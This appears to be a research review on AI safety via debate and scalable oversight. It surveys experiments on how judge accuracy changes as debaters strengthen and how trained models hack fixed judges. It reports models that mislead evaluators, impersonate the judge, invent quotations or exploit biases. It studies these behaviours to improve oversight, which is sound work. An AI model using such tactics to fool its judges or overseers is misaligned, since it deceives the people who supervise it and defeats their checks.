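In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear trend of judges becoming more accurate as debaters got stronger. As in the New York University experiment, the debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. Software marked which of their quotations came from the text. The researchers made 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. Some used best-of-N, and others revised their drafts after another model criticised them.

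With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, debaters had higher ratings when they defended the truth, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

In consultancy, best-of-N helped lying consultants more than honest ones, so the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants improved. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, which left more room to improve at lying. In debates, the same technique was associated with higher accuracy, so having an opponent seems to explain the difference.

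Khan and colleagues also recruited human judges, who were right in 88% of debates between two copies of GPT-4 Turbo using best-of-16, while people without any help were right 60% of the time. But these judges saw debaters at only one level of strength, and Carro and colleagues tested people with only one debater, so neither study shows how human accuracy changes as debaters get stronger. Comparing the 88% with the 84% that judges scored when students debated doesn't show this either, because the judges and the rules differed.

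Even for model judges, the trend is least certain among the strongest debaters. GPT-4 Turbo stopped getting more persuasive when best-of-N went beyond 16 drafts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy as ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4, which is far below today's best models.

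### Other subjects and trained debaters

Having a hidden story to quote helps the honest debater greatly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the trend also appears without one. In three of their nine sets of questions, the debaters could read an article the judge could not. In the other six, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Five debaters, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4, each wrote a single opening argument for Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge.

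When an article was hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study. On text questions with nothing hidden, the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. Every debater still did better when defending the truth, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Best-of-4 raised Gemini's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this result a mildly negative sign because they use best-of-N as a substitute for training.

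The judge in these comparisons was as capable as the best debater, so it may not have needed much help on questions where it could see everything. But the results were broadly similar with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater instead of selecting among its drafts. They had a version of Llama 3 8B argue against itself and reinforced the speeches that made a judge more confident in the side they argued for. The model's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater. Training a consultant in a similar way had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

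### Why the judges became more accurate

In the original argument for debate, a strong honest debater wins by exposing the lie. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much rebuttal mattered by showing the judge speeches for both answers from models that had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in real debates and 68% with a single consultant. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing a case for each answer, and very little from the debaters' replies to each other. The judge was also as accurate after one round, before either side could reply.

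However, the trained debater had learned to quote about twice as much of the story. In Khan and colleagues' study, stronger debaters also used genuine quotations more often. A model judge became less accurate when the debaters could not quote, and more accurate when they could only quote. Human judges most often made mistakes because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

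These findings suggest an explanation for the upward trend. The text usually contains evidence for the true answer, and weak debaters often miss it but find more of it as they improve. This would also explain why the trend is weak when there is no hidden text.

If this is right, the improvement will stop once the honest debater reliably finds the best evidence. Further skill could still help it explain and refute, but the liar may also discover new misleading arguments. If the question is whether a piece of AI research is sound, there may be no passage that settles it.

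### A critic who knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied problems that the judge could see in full. One model wrote a program or attempted a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five pairings of debater and judge, and compared each with a consultancy, in which only the model that produced the solution defended it.

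In three of the five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 14 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the score hardly changed. The gain in one of the three improved pairings fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt.

In all five pairings, the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems, so that advantage alone did not determine whether debate helped. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied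 that the program had a special rule for that input and dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. If it also applies to people, a stronger critic will meet one condition more easily because it will know more that is worth passing on. The other condition will be harder to meet because the critic's objections may be too difficult for a person to check.

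Also, no one in the study was assigned to lie. In the successful pairings, the judge became about as accurate as the critic. That is a very good result when the critic is honest, but we don't know how accurate those judges would have been with a dishonest one.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell suspected in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies good judgement in judges above some threshold of ability and bad judgement in those below it. If they are right, more skilled debaters would make judges above the threshold more accurate and judges below it less accurate.

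Some evidence suggests that model judges need a certain level of ability to benefit from debate. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, did not benefit from debates about articles it couldn't see, and it did worse with debate than without it on text questions where nothing was hidden. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less accurate when Khan and colleagues' debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo did not.

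*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did about 6% better with the cooperative format, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues also describe the result of their own experiment as a capability threshold.

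But we may not be able to tell which side of the threshold a judge is on from its general ability alone. Carro and colleagues tested two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were both right about 85% of the time before reading debates by Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, although Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. If the threshold also varies between questions, as Irving and Askell warn, stronger debaters could make the same judge more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

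### How accuracy could rise and then fall

An example shows how this could affect average accuracy. Suppose both debaters consider the same number of possible arguments, and each recognises a winning argument if they find one. Each reply the honest debater considers has a 1% chance of exposing the lie. If none would expose it, the judge guesses.

One question in five is vulnerable, meaning that there are also false arguments the judge will accept whatever the reply. On a vulnerable question, each argument the liar considers has a 0.05% chance of being unanswerable in this way.

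| Arguments each side considers | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on vulnerable questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 82% | 78% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 61% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 80% |

Overall accuracy climbs from 55% to 92% over the first three levels, then falls to 80% at the fourth, where the judge is almost always wrong on the vulnerable questions. Someone who tested only the first three levels might expect nearly perfect accuracy at the fourth. Accuracy on the vulnerable questions had already dropped at the third level, but improvement on the other questions hid the drop.

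Accuracy falls late because unanswerable lies are much rarer than good replies, so only very strong debaters can find them. If only 5% of questions were vulnerable to such lies, overall accuracy would fall from 98% to 95% in the last step. A small experiment could easily miss that drop, although the judge would do just as badly on the vulnerable questions.

A judge with no vulnerable questions would keep getting more accurate as debaters got stronger. But when each side considers 100 arguments, that judge is right 82% of the time and the judge in the table 81%, so it would be hard to distinguish them with a test at that level.

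### A scaling law for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones as the difference in ability grows. They modeled oversight as a game in which a player called Houdini tries to get past a Guard. In debate, the judge is the Guard, and Houdini wins when the judge is wrong.

Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating in each role and plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expect the curve to stay flat while a model is too weak to play the game properly, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again when extra ability no longer helps.

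In the debates run by Engels and colleagues, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were neither better nor worse at getting false answers accepted. They find this promising because a specialised overseer might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. But the gains came from better judges, and people won't improve with each new generation of models. For human judges, the result suggests at best that accuracy would stay the same as debaters improve, which is less hopeful than the upward trend Khan and colleagues found.

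The debaters' flat line also has two possible explanations. Engels and colleagues expected it because the debaters oppose each other, so their gains should cancel out. But their own curve starts with a flat part, where models are still too weak for extra ability to help. If the debaters were on that part, judges would start making more mistakes once debaters moved beyond it. The experiment, which used prompted models and 20 questions from each of four datasets, can't show which explanation is correct.

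The study also estimates the chance of successfully overseeing a system whose general rating is 400 points higher, using a chain of intermediate models if that helps. The estimate is 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. This makes debate look much safer than it is, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a player who made random moves would almost never win the other games. The models in the study span only 274 points, so these estimates extend the fitted lines well beyond the data.

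### What has to stay equal

Irving and Askell hope that misleading the judge will be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are "reasonably well matched". Two copies of one model have equal general ability, but they may not be equally willing to argue their assigned sides. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when defending the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues say that honesty training may have held back their dishonest debaters too. Part of the truth's advantage in these studies may therefore come from the debaters' reluctance to lie, which could disappear in a debater trained only to win.

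The honest side also has to counter tactics that work whether or not the speaker is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an appeal to first impressions, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side was making the true accusation in some debates and the false one in others. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

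An honest debater who used the same tactics might win those points back. But if developers taught debaters to avoid manipulation and only the honest side complied, the liar would keep the advantage. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the other side couldn't respond to the rewritten speeches, and a good opponent might have pointed out the fallacies.

Evenly matched debaters don't ensure an accurate judgment if the honest one has the harder task, as it does against an obfuscated argument. Making both debaters stronger helps the judge only if it improves the honest debater's ability to find flaws more than the dishonest debater's ability to hide them.

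### Data that would reveal a turning point

Nobody has yet measured how human judges' accuracy changes across a range of debater strengths with the same questions and rules. Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. It would need roughly 1,200 independent verdicts at each strength to have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 88% to 84%. For comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, including those from training and pilot rounds.

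Rating truthful and dishonest debating separately could warn of a coming drop in judges' accuracy earlier than tracking average accuracy would. Judges become more accurate while the truthful rating rises faster than the dishonest one. If the truthful rating starts to level off and the dishonest one does not, accuracy is probably close to its peak, even if it is still rising. None of these ratings come from human judges yet.

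Repeated verdicts on the same question would show whether some false answers are becoming unbeatable. If 20 people each judged a different debate about one question, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least half would be wrong is less than one in 100,000. Even a few questions with that result would suggest systematic error. An increase in such questions as debaters got stronger would be worrying even if average accuracy was improving.

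An average over assigned sides includes many lies that a debater would never pick, so it would also help to know which answers debaters would choose for themselves. Kenton and colleagues looked at debates in which one side defended the answer the model itself preferred. On text questions where the judge could see everything, the model preferred the right answer 84% of the time, and judges were less accurate when it preferred the wrong one. In training, a debater free to choose its side would be rewarded for false answers on those questions, and judges' accuracy on them could start to fall while the overall average is still rising.

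## Judges before and after an attacker is trained against them

The models that argued before human judges were not trained on the verdicts, but debate training would reward them for every win. Researchers have studied the effect of such rewards by measuring how often a judge accepts wrong answers, training a model to win that judge's approval, and then measuring the same judge again. The judges in these studies are mostly language models.

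### A fixed judge and a hidden answer key

These experiments usually use maths problems with known answers. The model in training writes a solution, the judge decides whether it is right without seeing the correct answer, and that verdict is the reward. The judge stays the same during training, so any change in its error rate must come from the solutions it receives. The researchers use the answer key only to track accuracy. If approval and accuracy rise together, the model is getting better at maths, but if only approval rises, it is getting better at convincing the judge.

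In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school word problems. At the start, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 33% of separate test problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 61%. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows the seven judges that faced the smaller model. "Skill" is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.50.

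| Judge | Skill before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |

The first test understated every judge's later error rate by a factor of two to three. It also did not reveal differences between judges. Three of them accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers at first, but between 76% and 89% after an attacker was trained against them.

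The model's accuracy never rose by more than about three points, so solving more problems does not explain this approval. With the two least skilled judges, accuracy fell to 9% and 2%. The answers that fooled judges were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions with a mistake. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

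Wang also ran the same training with correct answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear improvement. The smaller model may have had little chance of raising its reward by getting more answers right, which makes the table something like a worst case. The larger model was able to improve, but it didn't clearly do so under the judges' rewards either. The share of its wrong answers that the strongest judge accepted rose from 22% to 54%.

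### The gap account and the judge account

There are two explanations for how fast and how far a judge fails as a model is trained against it. In the gap account, this depends on how the judge's ability compares with the model's, so each new generation of debaters would make the same human judges less reliable. In the judge account, it depends on the judge alone, so what a developer learns by measuring how badly a judge fails against one trained attacker should hold for later attackers too.

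Swapping in a weaker judge can't show which account is right, because it changes both the judge's strength and its gap over the attacker. Wang therefore picked pairs of matchups for which the accounts make different predictions. In one pair, the 0.5B model faced a judge about six times its size, and the 1.5B model faced one about five times its size. If the gap account were right, the first judge would hold out at least as long as the second, since it is further ahead of its attacker. But the 0.5B model took only about 26 training steps to get halfway from the judge's initial error rate to complete acceptance, while the 1.5B model took about 90 against its stronger judge. In the second pair, the difference was in the same direction.

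Across all twelve combinations of model and judge, the judge's initial skill had a correlation of −0.69 with how badly it eventually failed (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and consistent with zero. But initial skill and the capability gap overlap so much that twelve combinations are too few to separate them statistically.

The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the debaters, the situation debate is meant for. Only one judge was smaller than the model it faced. That judge showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved problems about as well as the model and came from a different family. The judge used for comparison already accepted nearly every wrong answer, so it could hardly do worse. The experiment also used only two sizes of attacker, so we can't rule out that a much more capable one would find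 weaknesses that neither of these could.

If a measurement taken before the attacker is trained could predict the later damage, a developer could assess a judge without a strong attacker. Wang screened eight candidate measurements on the first eight combinations, chose the best, fixed its predictions in advance and tested them on three new judges. The chosen measurement put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order. The simple skill score in the table got all three right, but a random ordering would do that one time in six, so the test was inconclusive. Even if the skill score ranks judges well, it poorly predicts the size of the damage. The two best Qwen judges differed by only 0.04 in skill, but after the attacker was trained, one accepted almost twice as many wrong answers as the other.

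### Training with an opponent

Wang's models argued unopposed, whereas Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trains a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two opposing roles. As Alice, it solves a competition maths problem, and as Bob, it criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the criticism and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

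When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts depended less and less on whether she was right. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

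With Bob in the game, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline is more useful, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Alice's impersonations also differ from the lies in the worked search example, where the attacker had to look for a new argument on every question. A trick that exploits the judge's habits can work on nearly every question. The DeepMind team found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve problems did. They suggest that a model judge's exploitable errors vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do.

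Debate succeeded only after the team restricted Bob. In early runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, though Bob still tried bold type and capital letters. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

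Nobody could have learned all this from Bob's behaviour early in training, when he often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. This supports the suspicion that training would remove the reluctance of Khan and colleagues' prompted debaters.

The incentives could also favour honesty. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before.

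### When the critic wins unfairly

The DeepMind paper compares its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a solver and a critic in a similar game on easier maths problems. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. The DeepMind team note that Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of the problems, and limited how long it could reason.

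A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because what the solver learns depends less on the judge's overall error rate than on how differently the judge treats right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic is so aggressive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is now wrong about most correct solutions, but it is still four times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training should still favor correct solutions.

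This is also why the DeepMind team can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues his client's case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's dishonesty would be much harder to accept if people had to rely on what he said.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N selection to simulate training. The selection could overfit to the judge, though extra rounds of debate reduced this. Optimising the critic as well as the solver made no clear difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic.

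The difference between the two methods may explain the disagreement. Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model already produces, while training can make a very rare behaviour common. A red team that uses best-of-N instead of training to save compute could miss behaviour that training would make common in an attacker.

The DeepMind team suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. A panel of human judges would also be a fixed source of reward.

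### Training that misled human evaluators

The best-known evidence about human judges comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts and to write short programs, using substitutes for human approval as rewards. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on human judgments or preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot showed that human evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple inputs.

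The researchers then showed people answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
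|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Incorrect programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

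Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models saw none of the text. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly and its reward did not depend on correctness, it is unsurprising that it learned to sound correct. In their reruns, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

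Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training runs with the full texts and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original. The result therefore depends on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

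In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, members of the original paper's team say that popular training software commonly cuts text from the reward model's input. They say they withheld the text on purpose, to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long document.

The criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default, but it doesn't change the measurements in the table. Real evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training, even though the training never used their verdicts. This is still a relevant warning for judge tests, but the model in the story task could not find the truth, whereas a future debater may know the right answer and be able to win with it. Like Wang's smallest model, the story task's model shows what training produces when honesty brings little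 or no extra reward.

In a related experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model to deceive. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes how they rewarded it for writing wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems when a much smaller model would accept those solutions. After each round they retrained the small model on the deceptive solutions, and the next round's deceptions were subtler. Human contractors with little time per solution also became less accurate at spotting them, though they still caught a fairly high share. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

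The same training rewarded correct solutions that the small model could follow, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging those. In this experiment, both the honest and the dishonest skills that a model learned from a machine judge seemed to carry over to people. This gives some support to the idea that an opponent trained the same way could help a human judge.

### What carries over from model judges to people

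The error rates almost certainly don't carry over to human judges. A person is unlikely to accept a solution because it contains a comment saying that the judge is convinced, and someone with a calculator would notice that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31. But people have weaknesses of their own that an attacker trained against a machine judge might never find.

Wang roughly gauged how much judges have in common by showing Llama 3.2 3B wrong answers that had fooled other judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had almost no extra success. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges did somewhat better, although some of them were correct answers that the scoring software had misread. If this pattern is real, attacks that work on a strong model judge may be more likely to work on people than those that work on a weak one. But all these judges were language models, which differ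 from people much more than they differ from each other.

Limits on how often a human judge can be questioned offer only limited protection, because an attacker can be trained with relatively few verdicts. Wang's training used 64 per step, or 9,600 over 150 steps. With the smallest Qwen judge, the 0.5B model needed about 900 verdicts to get 30% of the way from the initial error rate to complete acceptance, and with the strongest it needed about 3,200. Khan and colleagues collected about twice as many human judgements for a single study, so a well-funded developer could pay for training on this scale.

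An attacker would probably learn less from a human verdict than from the graded scores Wang's judges returned, which show whether a failed attempt came close. People are less consistent, differ from one another, and can become suspicious, like the quiz takers who followed Claude's advice less often after catching one of its lies. A larger model attempting longer and harder tasks might also need many more verdicts than these small ones did. So the comparison shows only that such an experiment could be affordable, not how many verdicts an attacker would need to learn to fool a human judge.

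Developers usually train against a model that imitates human judges, as in RLHF, and they can query it as often as they like. The DeepMind team consider direct human judgement hopelessly impractical for tasks that run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so they expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead. An attacker trained against an imitation of people can exploit both the errors it copied from them and errors of its own. People would notice many attacks that exploit the imitation's own errors, but attacks that exploit the copied errors would fool them too.

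### Training against a simulated person

A red team could go further and train its attacker against a simulated person who takes part in the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such simulations resemble people. GPT-5 tried to change participants' minds, and the participants rated their belief after each message. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed theirs substantially near the beginning, then gradually went part of the way back.

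Simply asking a language model to play the person worked badly. One persuader in the study only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, this moved the simulated person further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation, repetition shifted the simulated person's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 shifted it by less than one. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by their success with this simulation, this persuader came second, ahead of four leading models. An attacker trained against the simulation could learn to win by repetition.

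The researchers also built a simulation that keeps track of several connected beliefs and updates them after each argument. With this version, repetition ranked last. A model that rated how human conversations seemed gave this version's conversations 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the simple simulation's. But the two simulations had almost the same error in predicting the beliefs of particular people. The topics were mostly matters of opinion, such as whether social media make people stupid, so the study doesn't show whether either simulation behaves like someone trying to work out which debater is lying.

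Moore and colleagues warn that training against an inaccurate simulation could reward the wrong strategies, and they leave open whether persuaders trained this way would succeed with people. Researchers would have to test such an attacker on real judges before they could interpret its results. If it failed to fool them, it might only have learned tricks that work on the simulation.

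## Test designs and debate rules that allow for stronger attackers

Developers cannot test a judge against debaters they have not trained yet. But they can change the test so that weaker attackers reveal more about the judge, or change the debate rules so that debate relies less on the judge's resistance to persuasion. Each change rests on an assumption, and there is already evidence against some of these assumptions.

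### Giving the attacker unfair advantages

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to help the attacker. An experimenter can give him days to prepare, the judge's past verdicts and software that drafts hundreds of arguments. The rules could also let him see the honest opponent's reply to an argument and withdraw the argument if the reply is good. These advantages stand in for abilities a future debater might have unaided, such as predicting the judge or foreseeing a rebuttal.

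The detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* gave the attacker some help of this kind by screening debates with model judges. After language models had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, the experimenters showed each debate to six other models and kept it only if at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. The debates that passed moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, but people never saw the rejected ones, so we can't tell how much the screening added.

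Helping the attacker also changes how to interpret the result. If he is weaker than future debaters, his wins are more informative than his losses. The reverse is true if he has advantages that no debater would have against an equal opponent, because a judge who resists him has passed an unusually hard test. A developer could run the test with and without these advantages. A judge who accepts 3% of false answers in a fair debate and 6% in an unfair one looks fairly safe, but one who goes from 3% to 60% does not.

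This approach assumes that extra resources can make up for a lack of skill. That is plausible for predicting a judge's decisions, because past verdicts help a lot, but less plausible for inventing a new kind of argument. An attacker unfamiliar with obfuscated arguments would probably not discover how to construct them by writing more drafts.

### Handicapping the judge

Experimenters can also weaken the judge until the gap between debater and judge resembles the one they expect later. The story experiments did this by hiding the text from the judge. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind chose a weaker model as judge to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of AI to supervise the next. That judge could solve about 66% of the maths problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon exceeded it.

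A related design is called sandwiching. The DeepMind team trace it to Cotra (2021) and to Bowman and colleagues (2022), and describe it as a weaker group of people using a model to match the performance of a stronger group. The model is sandwiched between the two groups because it is more capable than the first and less capable than the second. The stronger group makes it possible to check whether the weaker group's supervision worked, which nobody could do if the model were more capable than everyone.

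A sandwiching experiment can look successful even if little supervision takes place. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and a model is right 80% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 88%, better than the model alone, without checking anything the model told them. If the model began lying whenever it expected the person not to know, the score would fall to 40%. We can learn about dishonest debaters from a sandwiching experiment only if the model is trying to mislead.

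A handicapped judge must also make the same kinds of mistakes that an ordinary judge would make against a better attacker, and it might not. Hiding a text deprives the judge of information, while a far more capable debater might show the judge everything and still be impossible to follow. The difference matters in practice. Shah and colleagues note that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker model for its own answer.

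Khan and colleagues sorted their human judges' mistakes by cause. Some happened because the honest debaters chose poor quotations. In 25 cases, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Only nine cases involved a debate that was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. With a superhuman debater and no text hidden from the judge, poor quotations would probably cause fewer mistakes and hard-to-follow debates more.

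Wang's experiments with model judges suggest that matching the size of the skill gap between judge and attacker is not enough either. Two matchups had similar gaps (1.76 and 1.49 on Wang's scale), but the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose 30% of the way from its initial level to 100% after 14 training steps in one and 45 in the other. The wrong answers that had fooled the weakest judge also rarely fooled a judge from another model family, so some of the weaknesses an attacker finds may be specific to the handicapped judge.

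For human judges, a handicap that leaves all the evidence in view probably simulates stronger future debaters better than one that hides some of it. The judge could be a layperson reading technical material, or an expert with too little time. Researchers could test this with existing attackers by comparing handicapped judges facing a weak attacker with ordinary judges facing a stronger one. If both groups fall for the same tactics on the same questions, the handicap is a reasonable substitute for a stronger attacker within the range of strengths tested.

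### Stating how strong the attackers were

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by making a narrower claim than that a judge is reliable. For example, the developer could report that judges of this kind, under these rules, accepted at most 5% of false answers from attackers who chose among up to 100 drafts and had learned from 2,000 earlier verdicts. Testing judges against attackers of several strengths would also show whether the error rate rises as attackers improve.

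A claim like this holds only until a stronger attacker appears. The developer can check whether a new attacker is stronger by having it and the old one defend the same false answers against the same honest opponent. About 200 debates with each would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in how often the attacker fools the judge.

However, a new debater may be no stronger on average and still have found a tactic that works on a few questions nobody tested. Debaters can also improve so quickly that a retest at the end of training comes too late to prevent the damage. One of Wang's judges started to fail within 14 training steps.

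The closest match to the debater in training is a copy of it. Developers could pause training at intervals, assign the copy false answers to defend, and test fresh human judges against it. This would remove most of the gap between the test persuader and the debater at that moment, but the copy might not lie well on request. When the DeepMind team told their debater to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction. Developers would probably have to train the copy further, rewarding it only for winning with false answers.

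### Comparisons and negative results

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell warn that an absolute result about one form of debate, such as 90% confidence that it is truth-seeking, might not carry over to advanced AI. They are more hopeful about relative results, which show that one form of debate is reliably better than another. Both forms might become less accurate as debaters improve, but the better one might still be better.

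Comparing debate rules using today's attackers relies on the assumption that the ranking of the rules won't change with stronger ones. Irving and Askell's cat-and-dog game shows how it could. Making both players name details quickly works better than giving them time to think when the liars are human, but perhaps not when they are AIs. So a comparison needs attackers of at least two strengths. The better rule's lead is more likely to last if it grows as attackers get stronger than if it shrinks.

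Irving and Askell also argue that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as systems become more advanced. If a mediocre liar can beat a judge, a better liar should be able to as well.

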